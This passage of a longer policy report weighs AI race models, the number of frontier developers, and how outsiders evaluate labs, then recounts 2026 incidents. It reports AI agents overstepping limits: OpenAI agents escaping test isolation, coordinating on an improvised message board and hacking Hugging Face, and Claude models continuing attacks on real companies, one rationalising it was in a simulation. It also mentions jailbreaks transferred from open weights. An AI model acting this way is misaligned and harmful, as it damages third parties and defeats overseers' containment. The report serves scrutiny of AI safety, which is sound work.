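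Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. A merger leaves no excluded team to keep racing. OpenAI's 2018 pledge to step aside and assist a careful rival was an offer of roughly this kind. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend building trust, since lower enmity always lowers the risk in their model. Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build AI first would count as high enmity. He may be right about those states, but by the model's logic, enmity makes a race more dangerous even when it is justified.

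### Would a race between two be safer?

Reducing the number of developers to two does not end the race. *Racing to the Precipice* puts the chance of disaster at 50% when the two are determined enemies, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes simulation games in which a race between two American technology firms led them to ignore or minimise safety work.

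Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, a leader eventually pauses to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last.

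Firms that care only about profit will pace themselves only if racing carries a high risk of disaster. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let α − β be the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. Pacing is more profitable for the pair than racing only if racing brings an effective disaster rate above (1 − *g*)(α − β). If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and safety moves at half speed, that threshold is 5% a year, far more than the public would be likely to accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted society's losses.

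Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react later. Real developers make decisions continually, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide. That result supports measures such as embedded evaluators, which let rivals see that a competitor is holding back.

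Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The preprint comes from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions and has not had peer review. The Future of Life Institute has itself called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. The states' choices depend on four things:

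- the leader's advantage in capability
- how much better it is to win than to lose safely
- uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable
- the cost of a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win

Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the preprint's scale). The preprint's formulas then give three outcomes, depending on how much harm a catastrophe would do. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race ("Preemption" in the preprint's terms). If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same ("Trust"). Above that, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

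An unequal race can produce a fourth outcome, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. Subversion then occurs if a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

In a September 2026 column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha used this result to argue against Amodei's pacing plan. He said subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. He is right about the laggard's motives, but a weaker laggard is also less likely to win. In the example, doubling the leader's advantage cuts the laggard's chance of beating a pausing leader from 38% to 8% and the risk of catastrophe from 5.7% to 1.1%.

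This is the best support the two-player models give for holding a rival back. But when both states race, the risk is 15% whoever wins, so weakening the laggard makes the world safer in this model only if the leader uses its advantage to pause. The argument doesn't support limits on rivals when the company or country asking for them keeps going at full speed.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about restraint. If a disaster would ruin winner and loser alike, its harm appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting, so a bigger potential disaster deters nobody. But Tan assumes that the race is already under way, that coming second is worth almost nothing, and that waiting leaves a player just as exposed to its rival's mistakes. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses reduces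 the overall danger, so fear of catastrophe can restrain it. Tan's remedies would not exclude anyone either. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize so that coming second matters less.

These models have only two players, so they don't show what happens when a third or tenth competitor joins. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain, but they infer this from Armstrong and colleagues and leave the calculation to future work.

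### One mistaken judgement can be enough

The number of developers can also matter when nobody is racing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine *N* agents, any one of whom could take a step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each can misjudge whether the step is worthwhile. If the step is harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the harm is one standard deviation of the agents' errors, a single agent has about a 16% chance of going ahead, and with four agents acting separately, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

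Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, since one developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it. Once five other groups had rebuilt GPT-2, OpenAI could delay a full release only as long as all five also held back. Commercial pressure probably makes the problem worse, because a developer that profits from a release has a reason to overestimate its benefits.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest countering the curse by having agents share their evidence, vote, or defer to an institution that decides for all of them. They do not propose reducing the number of agents. Molecular biologists took a similar approach in 1974, when they suspended certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference agreed on guidelines the following year. Having more people can even help when they decide together, because the average of many independent judgements tends to be more accurate than a single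 one. An authority that tests every developer's model could therefore lift the curse within its jurisdiction without excluding any developer. The problem would remain between countries, since the most permissive one would determine the risks that the rest of the world faced.

The curse also works in reverse when any one of several bodies can block an initiative, because the most pessimistic body then decides and too many good initiatives fail. This would happen if a release needed approval from several regulators, or from a committee of incumbents that each had a veto.

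Two online replies question how much the argument matters in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on a point that Bostrom and colleagues concede: history does not clearly favour conformity, since dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. But they also suggest that successful rebels may be more memorable, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly. This history is less reassuring about actions that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because society might not survive to learn from the mistake. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational agents would, but they doubt that people can make the necessary calculations.

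### Adding up the risks

The same arithmetic works for accidents when developers differ. If developers 1 to *n* have independent probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ of causing a disaster over some period, the probability of at least one disaster is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*ₙ)

In a hypothetical example, three incumbents each run a 2% risk and seven entrants each run a 5% risk. The incumbents alone give P = 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, while all ten developers give P = 1 − 0.98³ × 0.95⁷, or about 34%. Excluding the entrants seems to prevent most of the danger. It would help even if the entrants were as careful as the incumbents, since ten developers at 2% each give about 18%.

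But the calculation assumes that each incumbent's risk stays at 2% after its competitors have gone. If losing rivals and outside scrutiny pushed that risk above about 13%, the three incumbents together would be more dangerous than all ten developers were before. If the entrants had been as careful as the incumbents, that threshold would be only 6.5%. Better rules could also reduce risk more than exclusion does. If a common standard brought all ten developers down to 0.5% each, the total risk would be about 5%, slightly less than that of three incumbents at 2% each.

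The formula assumes that developers fail independently, but they use similar methods and may share the same blind spots. In the extreme case, the entrants would all fail together, and they would fail whenever an incumbent did. The total risk for all ten developers would then be 5% instead of 34%, and the entrants would add three percentage points to the risk instead of 28. The formula also assumes that developers don't influence one another, so it leaves out how rivals make each other hurry and how they might expose each other's faults. Someone who uses it to argue for fewer developers has to estimate these effects separately.

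### What concentration would cost

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) compare the dangers of competition with those of concentration. Foundation models are large AI models that other companies can adapt to many uses. Korinek also co-wrote the 2023 proposal for regulating frontier models, so he does not oppose AI regulation in general. He and Vipra accept that competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research and that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. They even prefer a monopoly by a responsible developer to "breakneck competition", because a monopoly would give society time to understand and regulate the technology.

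However, they think concentration could speed AI up. A few companies with monopoly profits can buy more chips and hire more researchers, both of which are scarce, and may therefore build powerful models sooner than many smaller companies would. If so, excluding competitors would not provide the extra time that was meant to justify it.

Concentration also creates shared points of failure. If much of the economy runs on adapted versions of one model, an error in that model, or malicious data added to its training set, can spread to every version before anyone notices. A developer could also cut off businesses that depend on its model. A concentrated market may have fewer failures than a crowded one, but each would reach more people, and P doesn't measure the size of a disaster.

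Customers who cannot easily switch have little power to punish poor quality, and Vipra and Korinek argue that companies in concentrated markets therefore have less reason to improve it. Such companies also have more to gain from lobbying. If they capture their regulator, the government loses some of its ability to enforce safety rules on the developers it has chosen to rely on. Korinek and Vipra warn in a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), that concentration in much more capable AI could lead to an "unprecedented accumulation of power". If developers became more powerful than the government, having fewer of them would no longer make monitoring easier.

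Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to challengers and hold leading developers to high safety standards, much as they regulate public utilities. Under that policy, governments would accept having only a few developers if high costs led to that, but they would not deliberately keep others out.

All of this assumes that an excluded developer stops work. It might instead move to a more permissive country or continue in secret, probably with less supervision. In the example with ten developers, suppose that three of the seven entrants continue elsewhere and that their risk doubles to 10% each. The total risk is then about 31%, only slightly below the original 34%. If four continue, it rises to 38%, which is higher than if no one had been excluded. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, secrecy would also make the remaining developers less willing to slow down, because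 they could not see who was catching up. Sinha notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. However, training a frontier model is so expensive that many excluded developers could not afford to start again abroad.

### What researchers have measured

The choice between the two cases depends mainly on four quantities:

- how a developer's own risk changes when it gains or loses a rival
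- how much riskier entrants are than incumbents under the same rules
- how often different developers' safeguards fail together
- how many excluded developers would continue elsewhere, and how carefully

Nobody has measured any of these for catastrophic accidents. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing comes from surveys of what researchers believe about superintelligence, not from comparing developers that raced with developers that paused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can increase it, and that the effects of competition need to be established in each setting.

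The most direct evidence about the effect of rivals comes from a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more immediately. It also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. The 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected players facing a higher maximum risk to be more careful.

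The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too.

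The experiment suggests that one careless competitor can make another careless, which is a reason to hold all competitors to the same standard. It cannot show whether three competitors are safer than ten, because each player had only one opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, whose choices were more extreme than people's.

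Researchers have some evidence about shared failures. Vipra and Korinek cite work from 2023 in which attackers used the published weights of Meta's Llama model to devise prompts that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Those safeguards were evidently not independent, although defeating a chatbot's safeguards is much less serious than causing a catastrophe. Researchers can also partly measure the relative safety of entrants and incumbents, using developers' published tests and records of incidents.

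Korinek and Vipra found at least 14 companies competing with frontier models in October 2024, according to *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. A regulator who wanted fewer developers would have to choose a number, but no one has yet estimated how total risk changes between three developers and 14.

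## How can an outsider check whether one developer is safer than another?

An outsider can look at a developer's published safety documents, independent scorecards, government tests, incident reports, and the findings of evaluators who work inside the company. These sources show fairly well what a company promises and how much it discloses. They are much worse at showing how likely the company is to cause a catastrophe, and they rarely allow a fair comparison between two companies.

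A record free of catastrophes is weak evidence of safety, because even a dangerous developer would probably go years without one. Over five years, a developer would have a clean record 95% of the time if its annual risk of catastrophe were 1%, and 59% of the time if it were 10%. Outsiders therefore have to rely on less direct evidence.

### What developers publish about themselves

Each developer writes and pays for its own safety framework and the system cards that report its models' test results, and it chooses most of the tests. Outsiders can use these documents to check whether a company has kept its promises, but they cannot easily use them to rank companies, because each company sets its own thresholds. If one developer reports that its model is below its threshold for biological risk, and a rival reports that its model is above its own threshold, the first model may be less dangerous,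 or its developer may have set a higher threshold or tested the model less thoroughly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders could override its internal Safety Advisory Group. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no framework.

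Companies also change their own thresholds and promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

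Even a detailed safety report may not support its conclusions. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, which describe the dangers of its models and its measures against them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed the February 2026 report's claims about automated AI research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also relied substantially on evidence it had not made public, including internal test suites. Readers without special access could not have checked that evidence.

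### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public material and from a survey that the companies could choose to answer. Seven experts, all volunteers, used 37 indicators in six domains to grade each company against an absolute standard. They decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved, and the institute averaged their grades. The Future of Life Institute published these results:

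| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
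| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Index is the best public support for Anthropic's claim to develop AI more safely than its competitors. Anthropic leads OpenAI even without the grade for information sharing. When the other five letter grades are converted into points, Anthropic averages 2.4 and OpenAI about 2.0.

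But Anthropic has no lead over OpenAI in two of the domains that matter most to an argument about catastrophe. The two companies got the same letter grade for risk assessment, though the institute put OpenAI slightly ahead. They also got the same grade for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, and the panellists called the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". The Index therefore gives little reason to think Anthropic is better prepared than OpenAI for the worst outcomes, and no reason to think either is prepared enough.

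The grades assess company practice. They do not certify how safely a model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Eighteen of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, so a company can raise its score by publishing more without making its models any safer. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether all seven put Anthropic ahead or a few account for most of the gap.

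The ranking's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in early 2026, and one of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that campaigns for regulation. This may affect the ranking, because the institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to raise their future scores by bringing their public-policy positions into line with their safety commitments. That standard favours companies that support regulation, as Anthropic does. However, the reviewers also criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause and for its military work.

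### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes are in the best position to compare companies fairly because they can give every company's model the same test, and taxpayers pay for it. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency the Biden administration created in 2023. Companies submit models to it voluntarily. Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute.

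In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Andrew Strait, who recently left the British institute, says that nobody has set universal standards for testing the safety and security of AI systems, as regulators have in aviation and finance. A careless company can also opt out of voluntary testing. Tests of a finished model show what it can do and how well its safeguards hold, but not how carefully the company trains its models or uses them internally.

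Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, complains that the companies want to set their own audit terms and pick their own evaluators, and are not asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. Stosz now works for Transluce, which itself evaluates models. His complaint applies more to the companies' voluntary commitments than to Anthropic's legislative proposals, which call for mandatory testing under government authority.

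### Incident reports

Incident reports have the advantage of describing actual failures. Companies write most of them, at their own expense, about failures they found themselves. Outsiders also find some failures. Transluce, for example, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites.

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many it has, how hard it looks for them, and how much it discloses. Suppose company A has 10 incidents in a year and finds and reports 8 of them, while company B has 20 and reports 2. A appears to be four times as dangerous as B, although it had half as many incidents. If a regulator punished companies according to the number of incidents they reported, A could reduce its punishment by closing the team that finds incidents.

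To correct the figures, an outsider would need to know what share of its incidents each company reports. One way to estimate this is to have an outside evaluator search independently. If the evaluator finds 5 incidents at A, of which A had already reported 4, that suggests A reports about 80% of its incidents, so its 8 reports imply a total of 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10. If the evaluator finds 10 at B, of which B had reported only 1, B's reporting rate is about 10%, and its 2 reports imply a total of 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The method underestimates the total if some incidents are hard for everyone to find, and it is very rough with numbers this small. A fair comparison would also need to account for how serious each incident was and how much people use each company's models.

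The same bias affects voluntary risk reports. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, that the company had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He was slightly reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit to them all. But he was assuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. A reader who compared Anthropic with a rival that disclosed nothing could easily conclude that the rival was safer.

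### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could carry out the independent search for incidents that incident figures require. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's so that METR could assess the company's risks and publish the results.

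METR sent six people to Anthropic, where they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They do not normally see customer data, confidential legal advice or the details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, METR can say so publicly without revealing the content.

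Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and only METR is in the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval but see less than METR does. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A favourable review from the lowest tier is weaker evidence because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

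METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of the arrangement. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed the removals, described the missing evidence in general terms, and warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

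Anthropic's reason for the removals is defensible on safety grounds, since publishing its research methods could speed up the race it wants to slow. But the removals also protect its commercial secrets, and they leave readers dependent on METR's judgement. METR's independence and competence therefore matter more than they would if anyone could check its work.

Embedded evaluators cannot yet tell the public which company is safest, because they would need similar access at several companies and would have to apply the same tests at each. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. In 2026, METR carried out a risk assessment that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *What is METR,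 the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Yet Clubic reports that Anthropic limits access to its architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Evaluators who work at several companies could compare them, but could also leak their secrets.

### The dispute over METR's independence

METR's critics point to its funding, its social ties and its lack of power. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, claims that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

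METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations made or directed by their employees. That rule would cover a gift directed by Karnofsky, but not an independent decision by an organisation he helped to found. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds without naming their donors. METR's statement therefore neither confirms nor rules out the magazine's funding claim.

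Kevin Bass, a Substack author, made a more elaborate accusation. He claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. If so, a damaging report by METR could reduce its donors' wealth. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz and his wife did move an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. Forbes put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation.

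Moskovitz replied that the shares are all in the couple's foundation and bring the couple no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Neither reply rules out that a donor to METR holds Anthropic shares, and Bass has not shown that such a holding has affected METR's findings.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and argues that an accountant with ties this close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Several METR researchers used to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Beth Barnes, METR's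 chief executive, says that judging the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for them. That is a good reason to hire such people, but it also means that friendships between METR's staff and the companies' staff are likely to continue.

METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it protects Anthropic. METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and disclosed the heavy removals in November. This doesn't prove it would be as frank about a finding that could cost Anthropic billions of dollars. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, so readers can at least discount its conclusions.

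The objection about power is harder to answer. Gyges notes that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR also depends on AI companies for access and large amounts of free model use, and its team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that he would treat the findings as those of a pilot. METR could remove most of the doubts about its funding by publishing a complete list of donors, but only a law could give it a right to keep its access to Anthropic.

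### The Accenture contract

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. The American Conservative wrongly describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion.

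The underlying concern is still fair, because Anthropic pays Accenture for its work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it will fund the work directly because the matter is urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic conceded in the announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

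On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for an independent evaluator. No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. METR says it meets these conditions. It is less clear whether Accenture does. A fixed fee would satisfy the condition on pay, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed still has some reason to please the client. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it gains when they trust models such as Claude. But it has many other clients and is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's fees.

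### What an exclusive claim would need

If a fully independent evaluator tested every developer in the same way and ranked Anthropic first, that would support the claim that Anthropic is safer than its competitors. It would not show that only Anthropic can develop AI safely, because the tests would measure what each company does now, mostly under rules it wrote for itself. Supporting that claim would take evidence that competitors could not meet the same standard even if the law required it.

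The evidence would have to come from rivals that faced the same requirements, had enough time and information to meet them, and still failed. It would also have to rule out easily fixed causes. For instance, if rivals failed only because the leader kept a safety technique secret, the leader could share it.

The limited evidence available points the other way. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Index between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so a company's position is not fixed. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. Their ratings are poor, but this suggests that rules can improve the conduct of companies that would not improve it themselves. The institute also lists changes it thinks each company could make with "relatively modest effort",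 such as publishing a full safety framework. But controlling a dangerous model matters most and is far harder than writing a framework, so these changes do not prove that every rival could match the leader at it.

A better test may become possible if other developers give access to outside evaluators. OpenAI has promised access similar to Anthropic's, and Accenture will also work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. If evaluators with equal access applied the same standard to every developer, and one rival kept failing despite repeated chances to improve, there would be a case for restricting that rival. To justify a claim that only one company should develop AI, evaluators would have to find that all its rivals kept failing in this way.

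## What does the record of the leading developers and their rivals show?

In November 2026 Amodei conceded that Anthropic had made many mistakes but wrote that its "track record validates the overall strategy" of improving the industry by example. That year's events only partly support this claim. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic then accepted costly delays, but both kept training and releasing more capable models. The evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is stronger, though much of it is old.

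### The break-ins of 2026

All these break-ins happened during tests of how well a model could hack. In these tests, the model usually has to attack a target on an isolated network. Testers often switch off the filters that stop the public from using the model for real attacks, because they want to measure everything it can do. If the isolation fails, an unfiltered model with instructions to break into something can reach the internet.

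OpenAI had the most serious case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mainly on an unreleased research model escaped their isolated environment in July and shared their discoveries on a message board they improvised. They took control of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

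Nobody had told the agents to attack either company. They were looking for solutions to their test problems, and 93% of the problems they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring system required more. The attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, when agents were also taking over one of the company's research clusters. The team linked the activity to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July.

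OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity that month. But the leaders who handled a related system failure in early July did not know how significant it was, so OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore does not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings of May and June.

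Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. This rate, about one run in 23,500, does not measure Claude's restraint, because it also depends on how many runs had a working internet connection. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no connection, but it did have one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

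Three Claude models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it continued the attack. It gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- **Mythos 5** considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and it used credentials stolen from a security company to go further into that company's systems.
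- **An internal research model**, the newest of the three, broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also argued that its case was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI had judged its own incident to be as much a failure of alignment as of security.

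An open connection does differ from an escape, but Anthropic later weakened its own argument by admitting, in a fuller assessment of the incidents, that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its description of the review as "proactive" is also generous. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

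Meta and Google had similar failures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a case dated 5 August in which Meta's Muse model hacked another company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during a test by Irregular, the company that had supplied Anthropic's test environment. On 18 September Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

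The supplier Irregular played a part in both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, an example of competitors' safeguards failing together. Correcting Irregular's procedures would help both developers, while excluding either one would leave the fault in place at the other.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI locked away the research model responsible for most of the attack and delayed some of its training runs. It also isolated its tests more strictly, restricted internet access and used more computing power to monitor the reasoning that models write as they work. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first evidence of a break-in. It announced further measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), including changes to containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*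 summarises these measures.

Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company now tests models before release specifically for the behaviour it had missed. One test gives the model a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

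OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards on the company's public products would have caught the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic says the same about its own safeguards and the break-ins by Claude. If both companies are right, the public was in more danger from models in their laboratories than from the models on sale. A law that required tests only before release would not have prevented any of these incidents. Amodei's November principles therefore address this danger much more directly than his June framework did.

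### The British test of seven models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison, though by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The report's figures break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
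|---|---|---|---|
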